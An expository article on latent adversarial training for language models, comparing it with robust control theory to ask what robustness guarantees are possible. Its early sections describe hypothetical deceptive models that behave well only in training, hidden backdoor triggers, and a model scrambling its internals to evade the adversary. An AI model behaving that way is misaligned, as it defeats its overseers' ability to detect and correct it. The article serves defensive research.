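# Perturbation models of hidden activations and the robustness guarantees they could support

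## Hidden activations, adversarial training and what counts as a guarantee

Latent adversarial training trains a neural network to behave well despite interference with its internal computation. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a network fails and trains it on them. The latent version leaves the input unchanged, alters the numbers the network computes partway through, and trains the network to give the right output anyway. Its users hope that a network that withstands these changes will also handle inputs nobody thought to test.

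Robust control is a well-developed engineering theory for a similar problem, in which the designer does not know exactly how a machine behaves. It represents this uncertainty as an unknown but bounded disturbance inside the system, and gives conditions under which the bound is enough to prove that the system stays stable. Latent adversarial training also uses a bounded disturbance, but whether it can support a similar proof depends on which disturbances one chooses to bound.

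### Where the perturbation goes in

A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant, sets every negative entry to zero, and passes the result on. An activation is the vector that an intermediate layer produces for a given input.

Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP block, a small network that works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the stream. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the update at layer l as h(l) = h(l−1) +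 a(l) + m(l), where a(l) comes from attention and m(l) from the MLP. Because layers only add to the stream, a change made at layer 8 is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

A network can be cut at any layer into two parts, f before the cut and g after it. The first part turns an input x into an activation f(x), and the second turns that activation into the output g(f(x)). *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) calls f the "feature extractor" and g the "decoder". The cut does not require a natural boundary between understanding and speaking, although these names suggest one.

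Measuring the size of a change to an activation requires a norm, which is a rule that assigns a length to a vector. Of the three common norms, L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, L2 is ordinary straight-line length, and L∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry. The vector (3, 4) has length 7 under L1, 5 under L2 and 4 under L∞. All the changes whose length is at most ε form a norm ball of radius ε. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, points out that in two dimensions this ball is a diamond under L1, a disc under L2 and a square under L∞. The choice of norm matters much more in high dimensions. For example, adding 0.1 to each entry of a vector with 4,096 entries is a change of length 0.1 under L∞ and 6.4 under L2.

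### Two training objectives

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the ordinary and latent objectives in matching notation. Here θ is all the weights of f and g, yᵢ is the output that example xᵢ should produce, and L is the loss, which grows as the output gets worse.

| Method | What the adversary changes | Objective |
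|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | the input, before f | minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ) |
| Latent adversarial training | the activation, between f and g | minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) |

The two lines differ only in the position of one bracket. In both, an inner search looks for the change δ within the ball that raises the loss most, and an outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The usual inner search is projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss changes with each entry of δ, moves δ a little in the direction that raises the loss, returns δ to the edge of the ball if it has moved outside, and repeats.

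For language models, it matters in practice whether the perturbation is applied to the input or to the hidden activations. Text is discrete, with no word a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so an attacker cannot follow a gradient from one prompt to the next and has to search over tokens by slow trial and error. Activations are continuous, so the attacker can use gradients on them directly.

Many recent implementations also give the adversary a target. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), each training prompt comes with a harmless completion and a harmful one, and the adversary tries to make the harmless one less likely and the harmful one more likely. It takes 16 gradient steps within an L2 radius of 6.0, perturbing the residual stream at the embedding (the vectors that enter the first layer) and at layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private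 Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the same method to defend against leaks of private information, with 8 steps and a radius of 2.0, at four depths between 20% and 90% of the way through the model.

The effect of a change of length 2 or 6 depends on the length of the activations at that layer and on what g does with them, so the larger radius does not show that the first model learned to withstand interference three times as strong. Casper and colleagues, who ran experiments at several radii, concede that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and hard to choose on principle. This is an obstacle to any guarantee, because a guarantee must specify a radius.

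### The Agent and the Surgeon

Training against changes to hidden layers is older than its use in AI safety. Casper and colleagues trace it to 2018 work on image classifiers, which mostly aimed for robustness to small changes in pixels. In June 2022, Adam Jermyn proposed it in a forum post called *Latent Adversarial Training* to address deception, where a model might behave well in training because it recognises that it is in training, and badly once deployed. He presented the method as a form of relaxed adversarial training, an earlier proposal in which the adversary need not produce an actual input.

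The post describes two systems. The Agent, which is the model in training, reads an input and computes its internal state and its output. The Surgeon has access to all of this and looks for an edit to the internal state that makes the Agent do badly, such as adding 5 to one neuron. The training step then updates the Agent while treating the edit as fixed. The Surgeon could follow gradients or try random edits and keep the damaging ones. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to stay simple, closer to a fuzzer (a program that feeds corrupted data to software to see what breaks) than to a clever model, because a clever Surgeon might pursue aims of its own and train the Agent to serve them.

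An example illustrates the argument for perturbing hidden activations rather than inputs. Suppose an Agent misbehaves only when it sees a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem. An adversary restricted to inputs would have to solve the problem to expose the Agent, which is infeasible. But the Agent has to represent somewhere whether the solution has arrived, and its later layers have to use that representation to determine its behavior. A Surgeon only needs to find and change this representation to trigger the misbehavior, without solving the problem.

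An unrestricted Surgeon is useless, though, because it always wins. If the goal is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final activations straight towards the tokens that spell it, and no training of the Agent will help. Jermyn therefore put three limits on the Surgeon:

- It must stay away from the last few layers, where it could write the output itself.
- It may touch only a small share of the activations in a layer, with 10% as the example, since otherwise it could replace the Agent's whole state.
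- Its changes must be bounded in size, since an extreme value in even one neuron can probably wreck the output in uninformative ways.

These restrictions on location, direction and size together form a first sketch of a perturbation set, the collection of changes that a model has to withstand. Jermyn proposes them without a derivation and expects experiments on small models to show where the limits should lie.

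A commenter under the post pointed out a problem with the limit on size. The switch could be a single neuron whose value is huge when the cryptographic solution is present and tiny otherwise. A Surgeon that may change each neuron only slightly cannot flip this one directly. It has to find many small edits further upstream that add up to a flip, which may be as hard as the cryptographic problem. So the bound that gives the Agent a fair chance can also keep the Surgeon from finding the switch. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the edits in the L1 norm, which would allow a few large edits or many small ones. Someone replied that they preferred a cap calculated from the Agent's weights, since these limit how large an activation can get.

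Jermyn named a further weakness, which is that a model that is already deceptive might scramble its internal computation so thoroughly that the Surgeon cannot find harmful edits. The training therefore has to begin before the model becomes deceptive. Another commenter asked whether the training itself might push the Agent to scramble its internals to defeat the Surgeon. This matters because when the Surgeon stops finding harmful edits, the Agent may have become safe or may only have become hard to search, and the training loss looks the same in both cases.

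### What the perturbation stands in for

Outside the laboratory, almost nobody who wants to misuse a model can edit its activations, so they type text instead. Casper and colleagues use latent perturbations as a stand-in for differences between development and deployment that nobody can specify beforehand. Their examples include trojans, which are hidden triggers planted through the training data, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They say explicitly that the threat they have in mind is not an attacker with access to the latent space, and that resistance to latent perturbations is not their final goal.

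A stand-in can fail in two ways. It may leave out activation changes that real inputs cause, so training against it misses real failures. It may also contain activations that no input can produce, since f does not reach every point of the space it maps into. Casper and colleagues consider this second feature a strength because it lets the adversary reach a failure whose trigger nobody has found, and in most of their tests the latent method did better than the ordinary one. But a project at Oxford, which runs from March 2026 to July 2027 with Casper as a collaborator, is motivated by the concern that latent training on unrealistic internal states makes models overcautious and prone to refuse. According to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*, the researchers want to limit the perturbations to "reachable" states, those that achievable inputs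 could produce.

### Three claims about robustness

"This model is robust to activation perturbations of size ε" can mean at least three things, which are easiest to tell apart using the margin. The margin is the score of the output the model should choose minus the highest score among the other outputs. M is the smallest margin that any δ in the ball can produce in g(f(x) + δ). If M is above zero, no perturbation in the ball changes the model's choice. Li and colleagues define robustness this way for perturbed inputs, and the same definition applies to a hidden layer.

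The weakest claim is that the model withstood the attacks tried against it. An attack finds one δ, and M is at most the margin at that δ. A successful attack therefore proves that the model is not robust, but when an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) says that a failed attack gives an upper bound on robustness and only a certificate gives a lower bound. Latent adversarial training by itself gives only upper bounds, because its inner search is an attack. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the defences whose security nobody can formally analyse or quantify.

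A probabilistic bound is more informative, but its meaning depends on what the probability refers to. Randomized smoothing, the best-known method, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers. Statistics can then show that the averaged model keeps its answer for every change within some radius. The probability, often 99.9%, is the chance that the random sampling did not mislead the procedure. Chen and colleagues used this method to certify a detector of harmful prompts built on GPT-4o, with an average radius of about two changed tokens. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it covers only very small changes. Other methods give weaker guarantees. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) argues for replacing absolute guarantees with probabilistic ones because only the latter remain computable for large networks. When the probability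 is the share of random perturbations that cause harm, a low figure is reassuring about accidents but gives little assurance against an adversary, who does not pick directions at random.

A certificate is a proof that M is above zero, so it covers every δ in the set, including those that no attack has found. Finding M exactly is NP-complete even for simple networks, according to Li and colleagues, so practical methods compute a lower bound on M instead. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one may mean either that the model is fragile or that the bound is too loose. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) obtained certificates for image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, but they designed the network around the calculation and left out attention, which has no straightforward bound on how much it can enlarge a change.

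Besides the problem of scale, a certificate needs a stated property and a set of changes worth ruling out, and both are in doubt for language models. Rando and colleagues observe that "harmful" has no formal definition. They also recall that norm balls made sense for images because a classifier that fails inside a small ball is certainly defective. Robustness in the ball was therefore necessary, though not sufficient, since the classifier could still fail elsewhere. For activations, such robustness isn't even necessary, because a ball around f(x) may contain points that no input reaches. A model could fail at all of those points and still be safe on every possible prompt.

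The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, funds work on this problem through the Alignment Project, which gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects across alignment research in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists worst-case robustness among the problems to be solved and includes a carefully chosen latent perturbation among the possible causes of a single disastrous error. It describes robustness guarantees as the only line of defence once a model faces malicious users. However, the goal it sets for latent adversarial training is a high success rate at removing backdoors or resisting unfamiliar jailbreaks, which only measures performance against attacks somebody tried. The open question is which set of perturbations δ, of what size, in which directions and at which layers, would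 let researchers turn a record of survived attacks into a proof about the inputs and faults people fear.

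## How robust control bounds uncertainty inside a system

Control engineers had to choose perturbation sets long before anyone trained a neural network against one. They design controllers that measure what a machine, called the plant, does and adjust its inputs in response. They base the design on a mathematical model of the plant, called the nominal model, but the real plant never behaves exactly as the model predicts. Robust control developed in the late 1970s and the 1980s to deal with this mismatch.

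### Disturbances and uncertainty blocks

The simplest way to allow for the mismatch is to treat it as noise, an unpredictable outside signal added to the plant's inputs or outputs. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, describes the standard problem of the time as minimising the squared size of the response to a disturbance whose power at each frequency the engineer knows. Zames objected that engineers often know only that the disturbance belongs to some set, such as, in audio design, the narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 Hz. He also represented errors in the plant itself as a ball of possible plants around the nominal one.

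An error in the model of the plant, the system being controlled, can do more harm than a disturbance because the error's effect depends on the signals inside the system. To see what a disturbance does, suppose x is the deviation of a temperature from its target, and the controlled system shrinks it by a tenth at each step, so that x(k+1) = 0.9x(k). Now add a disturbance d(k) that never exceeds 1 in size. If the deviation starts at zero, it can never exceed 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. Doubling the disturbance doubles this limit, but the deviation stays bounded.

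If there is no disturbance but the coefficient is wrong, the system becomes x(k+1) = (0.9 + δ)x(k). If δ is 0.2, the deviation grows by 10% at each step, and after 50 steps it is more than a hundred times its starting value, however small that was. No bounded disturbance can make the nominal system's deviation grow without limit. Smith and Doyle (1992) point out more generally, in *Model Validation*, that a linear model with only additive noise cannot account for an instability that the nominal model does not predict.

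Control theory distinguishes a disturbance, a signal from outside the system, from an uncertainty block, an unknown map Δ from one signal inside the system to another. The engineer knows a limit on how much Δ can amplify a signal, but not Δ itself. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, calls the two kinds of uncertainty entirely different, since an error in the model of the plant (the system being controlled) can destabilise a system that is stable in the model. In latent adversarial training, the limit on the added vector δ does not depend on the size of the activation, which makes δ more like a disturbance than an uncertainty block.

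### Redrawing the system as M and Δ

To analyse a plant error, engineers separate what they know from what they don't. The textbook *Theory of Robust Control* calls this step "pulling out the uncertainties". In the temperature example, z is the signal that enters the unknown part and w is the signal that leaves it. Then z = x, w = δz, and x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k). The last equation does not contain the unknown δ, and it defines a system M that takes w and returns z. δ closes the loop by taking z and returning w.

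Most systems also have an outside input d and an output e that the engineer cares about, such as a tracking error. The known part then has four pieces, and the equations are

e = M₁₁d + M₁₂w

z = M₂₁d + M₂₂w

w = Δz.

Putting the third equation into the second gives (I − M₂₂Δ)z = M₂₁d, where I is the identity matrix. If I − M₂₂Δ has an inverse, one can solve for z and obtain

e = [M₁₁ + M₁₂Δ(I − M₂₂Δ)⁻¹M₂₁]d.

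With Δ = 0, this reduces to the nominal map M₁₁. If I − M₂₂Δ is singular (has no inverse), the loop has nonzero solutions even when d is zero, and these can be arbitrarily large. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, call such a loop unstable. When only stability matters, d and e can be ignored, and it is enough to study M₂₂, the block that Δ connects to. Engineers then call this block M.

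The method can handle several unknowns at once. Packard and Doyle give the example of a mass on a spring with a damper, where the mass, damping and stiffness are known only approximately. They write the mass as its nominal value times (1 + w_m δ_m), where δ_m is an unknown number of size at most 1 and the weight w_m is the relative uncertainty, for example 0.1 for a mass known to within 10%. They do the same for the damping and the stiffness, with unknowns δ_c and δ_k. After the redrawing, Δ is a diagonal matrix with δ_m, δ_c and δ_k along the diagonal. The other entries are zero because an error in the mass does not feed through the spring's error or the damper's.

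Larger systems work the same way. If three components each have their own uncertainty block, one can collect all the known parts into one M and all the unknown parts into one Δ with three blocks on its diagonal. Each component's error may be completely unstructured, but the combined Δ has a structure determined by how the components are connected. Doyle notes that M can also include scaling factors, so that every block has the same limit of 1.

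### Additive, multiplicative and frequency-weighted errors

An engineer also has to decide how the error combines with the nominal plant. Doyle and Stein's *Multivariable Feedback Design* (1981) compares two common forms for a linear plant G, described by its response to a sine wave at each frequency ω. L is an unknown relative error, and "size" means the largest factor by which the error can enlarge a signal at a given frequency.

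| Form | True plant | Limit at each frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | G + ΔG | size of ΔG below ℓₐ(ω) |
| Multiplicative | (I + L)G | size of L below ℓₘ(ω) |

Suppose the nominal plant multiplies a signal by 10 and the true multiplier lies between 8 and 12. The additive limit is 2 and the multiplicative limit is 20%. If the engineer adds a controller that doubles every signal before it reaches the plant, the combination multiplies the signal by between 16 and 24. The additive limit is now 4, but the multiplicative limit is still 20%. Doyle and Stein prefer the multiplicative form because the same limit holds with or without the controller.

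Both limits depend on frequency, because models are usually accurate for slow signals but not for fast ones. At low frequencies, the errors often come from known causes with a few unknown parameters, such as the slag and coal composition that change a power plant's behavior. At high frequencies, they come from resonances, time delays and diffusion, which few models capture. The multiplicative limit therefore starts well below 1 and rises above it as the frequency grows. Above 1, the error may exceed the nominal response, so even the sign of the true response is uncertain.

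Feedback suppresses errors well only when the loop strongly amplifies the signal travelling around it. But at frequencies where the multiplicative limit ℓₘ is well above 1, stability requires that amplification to stay below about 1/ℓₘ. So the engineer can use strong feedback only at frequencies where the model is accurate.

An uncertainty block can also represent behavior that the engineer already understands. Doyle and Stein mention nonlinear parts that an engineer can model accurately but cannot handle with linear design methods, and known dynamics that the engineer leaves out to keep the model simple. In both cases the engineer gives up some knowledge to make the calculation possible, and the limit on the block has to be wide enough to cover what was given up.

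### The small-gain theorem

The basic result about such loops, the small-gain theorem, uses only one number for each part, its gain. The gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size, where size is usually the square root of a signal's total energy. For a linear system, this is also the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. By the theorem, if M and Δ are each stable and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop they form is stable.

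To see why, suppose the product of the gains is 0.5 and a signal of size 1 enters the loop. The signal has size at most 0.5 after one trip around the loop, at most 0.25 after two, and so on, so the total is at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. For any product γ below 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), so a bounded input cannot produce an unbounded response. In 1981, Zames expressed the same argument algebraically as the series I − P + P² − …, which converges to the inverse of I + P when the gain of P is below 1.

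A series like this needs linear systems, but the theorem doesn't. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, set out to derive conditions for bounded feedback without assuming at the start that the system was linear or unchanging over time. The nonlinear argument uses two inequalities. If f is an outside signal that enters just before Δ, then the size of z is at most the size of f plus the gain of M times the size of w. The size of w is at most the gain of Δ times the size of z. Combining them gives

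‖z‖ ≤ ‖f‖ / (1 − γ),

where γ is again the product of the gains. This step would be circular if ‖z‖ were infinite, so a full proof first cuts the signals off at some finite time and then lets that time grow.

In the temperature example, a constant w of 1 eventually drives x to 10. M amplifies no other input more, so its gain is 10, and the theorem guarantees stability for every δ smaller than 0.1 in size. This limit is exact because at δ = 0.1 the coefficient 0.9 + δ reaches 1 and the deviation stops shrinking.

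Doyle and Stein show that for a linear system with a single unstructured error, the condition is exact in general, because whenever it fails, some error within the stated limit makes the loop unstable. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* obtains a similar result for certain nonlinear loops with a modified definition of gain. So the theorem's condition is no stricter than necessary when the engineer knows only the gain of Δ, but it can be far too strict when the engineer knows more.

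### The structured singular value

By the early 1980s engineers had found that a single unstructured Δ was too crude for many plants. In the mass and spring example, it would allow an error in the damper to respond to the spring's signal, which cannot happen. *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty* (Doyle, Wall and Stein, 1982) introduced the structured singular value, written μ, a measure that accounts for which errors can respond to which signals.

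For a matrix M and a prescribed structure for Δ, Packard and Doyle define

μ(M) = 1 / min{ σ̄(Δ) : Δ has the prescribed structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0 }.

Here σ̄(Δ) is the largest singular value of Δ, which is its gain in the L2 norm. The determinant is zero exactly when I − MΔ is singular, so the minimum is the size of the smallest allowed error that breaks the loop, and μ is the inverse of that size. A large μ means that a small error can break the loop. If no allowed Δ breaks the loop, μ is zero by convention. This happens when signals never return to where they started, as in a network that computes straight from input to output. For a system whose response varies with frequency, the engineer computes μ at each frequency and takes the largest value.

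A two-by-two example shows how much the structure matters. Let

M = [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]],

so that M multiplies the second signal by 10 and sends it to the first channel, and multiplies the first by 0.1 and sends it to the second.

Suppose first that Δ can be any two-by-two matrix. The largest singular value of M is 10, so the loop tolerates any error of size below 0.1. The error Δ = [[0, 0], [0.1, 0]] breaks it. This error leaks a tenth of the first channel's signal into the second channel, where M multiplies it by 10 and returns it to the first channel at its original size, so the signal circulates forever.

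If the engineer knows that the two errors are separate, Δ has the form diag(δ₁, δ₂) and the leak is impossible. The determinant of I − MΔ is then 1 − δ₁δ₂, because the factors 10 and 0.1 multiply to 1. It reaches zero only when δ₁δ₂ = 1, which requires at least one error of size 1 or more. The loop therefore stays stable for every diagonal error of size below 1, ten times the earlier limit, and μ is 1 instead of 10.

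Both calculations describe the same machine. Replacing 10 and 0.1 with 1,000 and 0.001 would lower the first limit to 0.001 and leave the second at 1, which is why Doyle warns that a test based on gain alone can be arbitrarily pessimistic. But the second limit holds only if the engineer is right about the structure. If the two channels leak into each other, even by a tenth, the guarantee for diagonal errors gives no protection.

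### Rescaling and the choice of units

For larger matrices, nobody can usually find the smallest destabilising Δ by inspection, and a direct search can get stuck. A method called D-scaling gives a bound by changing the units of the signals. Take D = diag(1, 10), which multiplies the numbers in the second channel by 10, as when one switches from metres to decimetres. In the new units M becomes

DMD⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]],

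whose largest singular value is 1. A diagonal Δ doesn't change at all, because each δ takes in a signal and returns one in the same channel, and both now have the same new unit. So the small-gain theorem in the new units guarantees that the loop tolerates every diagonal error below 1, which is exactly the answer that the determinant gave. (Packard and Doyle write the rescaling with the square root of D, so their D for this example would be diag(1, 100).)

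The original pessimism came partly from an accident of measurement. Whether a signal is in metres or decimetres has no bearing on whether a machine is stable, but it changes the gain of M. Searching over all permitted D removes this dependence, and the smallest gain that the search finds is an upper bound on μ:

μ(M) ≤ min over D of σ̄(DMD⁻¹).

Changing the units gives no such improvement when Δ is full, because it changes Δ too. The leak of 0.1 in the example becomes 1 in the new units. A radius for an unstructured error is therefore meaningful only in the units used to choose it.

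The search over D is computationally easy because the problem is convex and so has no false minima. Packard and Doyle express the requirement that the bound be below β as a linear matrix inequality, M\*DM − β²D < 0, which standard methods can solve. Here D now follows their convention, and M\* is the conjugate transpose of M. The resulting bound equals μ for up to three separate full blocks, but not always for four. In Doyle's experience by 1985, the bound never exceeded μ by more than about 15%, and for most matrices the two were nearly equal. Engineers at Honeywell, where Doyle worked, had relied on this close agreement before they had a proof of why it occurred. The mathematician Raymond Redheffer had proved the two-block case around 1960, but control engineers learned of his work only later.

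This upper bound proves that no error below a certain size can break the loop. Packard and Doyle pair it with a lower bound, which they find by searching for an error Δ that does break the loop. For a neural network, the upper bound corresponds to a certificate and the lower bound to an attack. When the bounds nearly meet, the engineer knows the true tolerance almost exactly. In the two-by-two example, one can compute the lower bound directly as the magnitude of M's largest eigenvalue, which is 1, so the bounds meet.

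These good results hold for errors that can be complex numbers. Complex errors suit unmodelled dynamics, which shift a signal's timing as well as its strength, but the error in a mass or a stiffness can only be real. Treating it as complex is safe but allows errors that cannot occur, while restricting it to real values makes the calculation much harder. Packard and Doyle report that computing μ exactly with real errors is NP-hard, which suggests that any exact method becomes impractical as the number of errors grows. Fu's *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* deals with the difficulty of even approximating μ with real errors.

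The μ test also assumes that the error Δ is linear and does not change over time. Packard and Doyle describe a stricter test, called Q, for errors that may be nonlinear or change as the system runs. Any system that passes Q also passes the μ test, but a system can pass the μ test and fail Q, and the gap between the two tests can be arbitrarily large. A guarantee against one class of errors therefore does not necessarily hold for a wider class, even if the errors are no larger.

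### Guarantees beyond stability

Engineers want more than stability. They may require, for example, that the output e never be larger than the outside input d for any Δ within its limit. Doyle and colleagues found a way to turn this requirement into another stability question.

The engineer adds a fictitious block Δₚ to the model, of size at most 1, that takes e and feeds it back as d. By the small-gain theorem, which is exact for a single full block, the gain from d to e is below 1 if and only if no such Δₚ can destabilise the loop. The requirement therefore holds for every permitted Δ if and only if the loop stays stable under every permitted combination of Δ and Δₚ. The engineer can check this by computing μ for the whole of M, with Δₚ and Δ as separate blocks on the diagonal.

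Packard and Doyle generalise the method. If a μ test can decide whether a matrix has some property, a larger μ test can decide whether the matrix keeps that property under every permitted Δ. This considerably widens the range of possible guarantees, but it applies only to properties that someone can write as a μ test.

### Describing a block by inequalities

An engineer may know more about Δ than its gain and diagonal pattern. Many systems contain a part that clips its input, such as a valve that can open only so far. If the limits are −1 and 1, the output w equals the input v when v lies between them, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. The output never exceeds the input in size, so the gain is at most 1. The output also has the same sign as the input, and these two facts together imply that w(v − w) ≥ 0 at every moment. The operation in a neural network that sets negative entries to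 zero obeys the same inequality, and some methods for certifying networks use this inequality.

Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, a report that preceded their journal article of 1997, turn such facts into a general method. An integral quadratic constraint is an inequality of the form

∫ [v̂(jω); ŵ(jω)]\* Π(jω) [v̂(jω); ŵ(jω)] dω ≥ 0

that holds for every input v of finite energy. Here v̂ and ŵ are the frequency components of the input and output, stacked into one column, and Π is a matrix that expresses what the engineer knows. With Π = [[I, 0], [0, −I]] the constraint reduces to the statement that the output has no more energy than the input. This recovers the small-gain theorem.

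To prove stability, one checks that the known part of the system strictly satisfies the opposite inequality at every frequency. Signals in the loop would have to satisfy both inequalities, and only zero signals can, so no signal can keep circulating without an outside input. The theorem also requires that the loop equations have a proper solution and that the constraint still hold when Δ is multiplied by any factor between 0 and 1. The proof starts at Δ = 0, where the loop is open and stable, and increases Δ to its full value in small steps, showing that the loop remains stable after each one.

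Megretski and Rantzer apply several descriptions of the same clipping block to one example, a feedback loop with controller gain k. Each row of the table uses an additional fact about the block.

| What the analysis uses | Proves stability for |
|---|---|
| The output is never larger than the input (small gain) | k below 1.37 |
| The output also has the same sign as the input (circle criterion) | k below 8.12 |
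| The clipping rule also stays the same over time (Popov criterion) | k below 8.90 |
| The rule also never decreases and is symmetric about zero (Zames and Falb) | every positive k |

The first figure comes from a version of the loop with an unknown delay, but it also applies without the delay because the calculation uses only the gain. The system is stable for every positive k. An engineer who knew only the gain could not have proved this for k above 1.37, and might have rejected a good controller.

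Several constraints can also apply to the same block. Any weighted sum of valid constraints is valid if the weights are nonnegative. As with D-scaling, a computer can search for weights that complete the proof by solving a linear matrix inequality. Megretski and Rantzer point out that if no weights work, some bounded system that obeys all the listed constraints destabilises the loop. The engineer then needs either a better controller or another fact about Δ.

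### Checking the bounds against measurements

All of these calculations require someone to supply limits on Δ. Smith and Doyle found no systematic theory for choosing these limits. They called the problem poorly posed because an engineer sees only the plant's inputs and outputs, and can often explain the same discrepancy as either noise or an error in the plant.

In the temperature example, suppose x starts at 1 and the next reading is 0.95, where the nominal model predicts 0.9. Either a disturbance of 0.05 or a plant error of δ = 0.05 would explain the reading. Repeating the experiment from a starting value of 100 would distinguish them, because the disturbance would give 90.05 and the plant error would give 95. Smith and Doyle say that in practice engineers run many experiments to separate the two effects.

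Smith and Doyle provide a test for limits that someone has already proposed. The test takes a nominal model, a structure for Δ, limits on Δ and the disturbance, and a record of one experiment. It determines whether some Δ and some disturbance within those limits would reproduce the record exactly. If someone had claimed that δ was at most 0.02 and the disturbance at most 0.01, together they could account for a discrepancy of at most 0.03 in the first experiment, so the reading of 0.95 would refute the claim. In realistic cases the search is much harder, and Smith and Doyle carry it out by finding the smallest Δ and disturbance that fit the data, using a method closely related to the calculation of μ.

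Engineers call this model validation, a name that Smith and Doyle consider misleading because experiments, however many, can only invalidate a model or fail to. They describe the confidence that comes from a record of successful tests as real but hard to quantify, because the next experiment may contradict the model. The test also accepts any Δ that fits the data, possibly a different one for each experiment, without showing that it corresponds to anything in the machine.

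An engineer who has merged several small uncertainty blocks into one large one can use the test to check whether the simpler model still covers the measurements. The test can also run continuously on a working machine. If the smallest Δ that explains the data grows slowly, the machine may be wearing out, and if it jumps, something has probably broken. The published method needed frequency-domain measurements and disturbances of bounded energy, which Smith and Doyle admitted were very restrictive conditions for designing experiments.

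### The parts of a control guarantee

A typical guarantee in robust control is conditional. If the plant behaves like the nominal model in a loop with some Δ of the stated structure and size, then the loop is stable and its gain from d to e is below 1. To obtain such a guarantee, an engineer needs a nominal model explicit enough to calculate with and a bound on Δ, including its structure and units, with some justification from physics or measurement. The guaranteed property must also be precise enough for a calculation to decide whether it holds, as stability and a limit on gain are.

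The theory connects these three things but supplies none of them. Smith and Doyle stress that its theorems apply only to the model, not to the physical machine. The bound on Δ links the model to the machine, and it is usually the hardest part to justify. One can compute μ just as easily for a bound chosen for convenience, but then nobody knows whether the proof applies to the machine.

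## When robustness to activation changes says something about inputs

In control engineering, a robustness guarantee based on a bound on Δ applies to a machine only if the machine's real error lies within that bound. Similarly, a bound on activation changes must include the changes caused by the inputs people worry about. If it does, a short proof shows that robustness to the activation changes within the bound implies robustness to those inputs.

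### The coverage argument

Let x be an ordinary input and let A be the inputs of concern, for example every prompt that a malicious user could type. Each x′ in A moves the activation at the cut from f(x) to f(x′). Write D for the collection of these moves:

D = { f(x′) − f(x) : x′ in A }.

Let S be the perturbation set. The argument needs two premises:

- Coverage: S contains all of D.
- Robustness: g(f(x) + δ) has the required property for every δ in S.

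Let x′ be any member of A, and let δ = f(x′) − f(x). By coverage, δ is in S, so by robustness g(f(x) + δ) has the property. Because f(x) + δ = f(x′), this is the model's output on x′. Since x′ was arbitrary, the model has the property on all of A.

The proof doesn't use a norm or a radius, so S can have any shape. It also covers faults, such as a rounding error or a damaged memory cell, that turn f into a slightly different map f̃. D then consists of the differences f̃(x′) − f(x) instead. One can also use several ordinary inputs with a set around each, as long as every f(x′) lies in at least one of the sets. However, f(x) has to include everything that g reads, which in a transformer means the residual stream at every token position. The property also has to suit every input in A. "The output contains no instructions for making a nerve agent" does, but "the output answers the question" may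 be right for x and wrong for much of A.

A certificate establishes the robustness premise, but coverage needs a separate argument because the certificate's calculation works equally well for any S, including one that leaves out half of D. The converse of the implication does not hold, since g may fail at a δ that no input in A causes.

### Describing inputs instead of finding them

The idea of testing a model on more than its real inputs comes from relaxed adversarial training. Paul Christiano proposed it, and Hubinger (2019) developed it under his guidance in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. They wanted a model that always behaves acceptably, and they counted honest mistakes and useless answers as acceptable. Nobody can list every input that might lead to unacceptable behavior during training, because some of those inputs depend on future events. Christiano therefore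 let the adversary submit a pseudo-input, which describes a situation, in place of an actual input.

Christiano set two conditions on these descriptions. Behaving acceptably under all of them must remain easy enough for the model, and if the model misbehaves under any of them, the adversary must be able to find one easily. "An input that contains X" is a legitimate description, but a distribution over inputs "that would cause the agent to want to kill ..." isn't, because it specifies the failure itself and no model could pass. Jermyn's unrestricted Surgeon, which writes the forbidden word into the last layer, also violates the first condition.

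The two conditions are in tension because a larger collection of descriptions gives the adversary more ways to expose a bad model and a good model more ways to fail. An activation perturbation counts as a description here because f(x) + δ stands for whatever inputs would put the model in that state, even if no one can identify such an input.

Hubinger thought a strict line between allowed and forbidden descriptions might be unnatural, and proposed weighting each one by how likely it is to come true. If α is a description and "bad" means that the model behaves unacceptably on an input drawn from deployment, the proposal is

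P(bad) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(bad | α).

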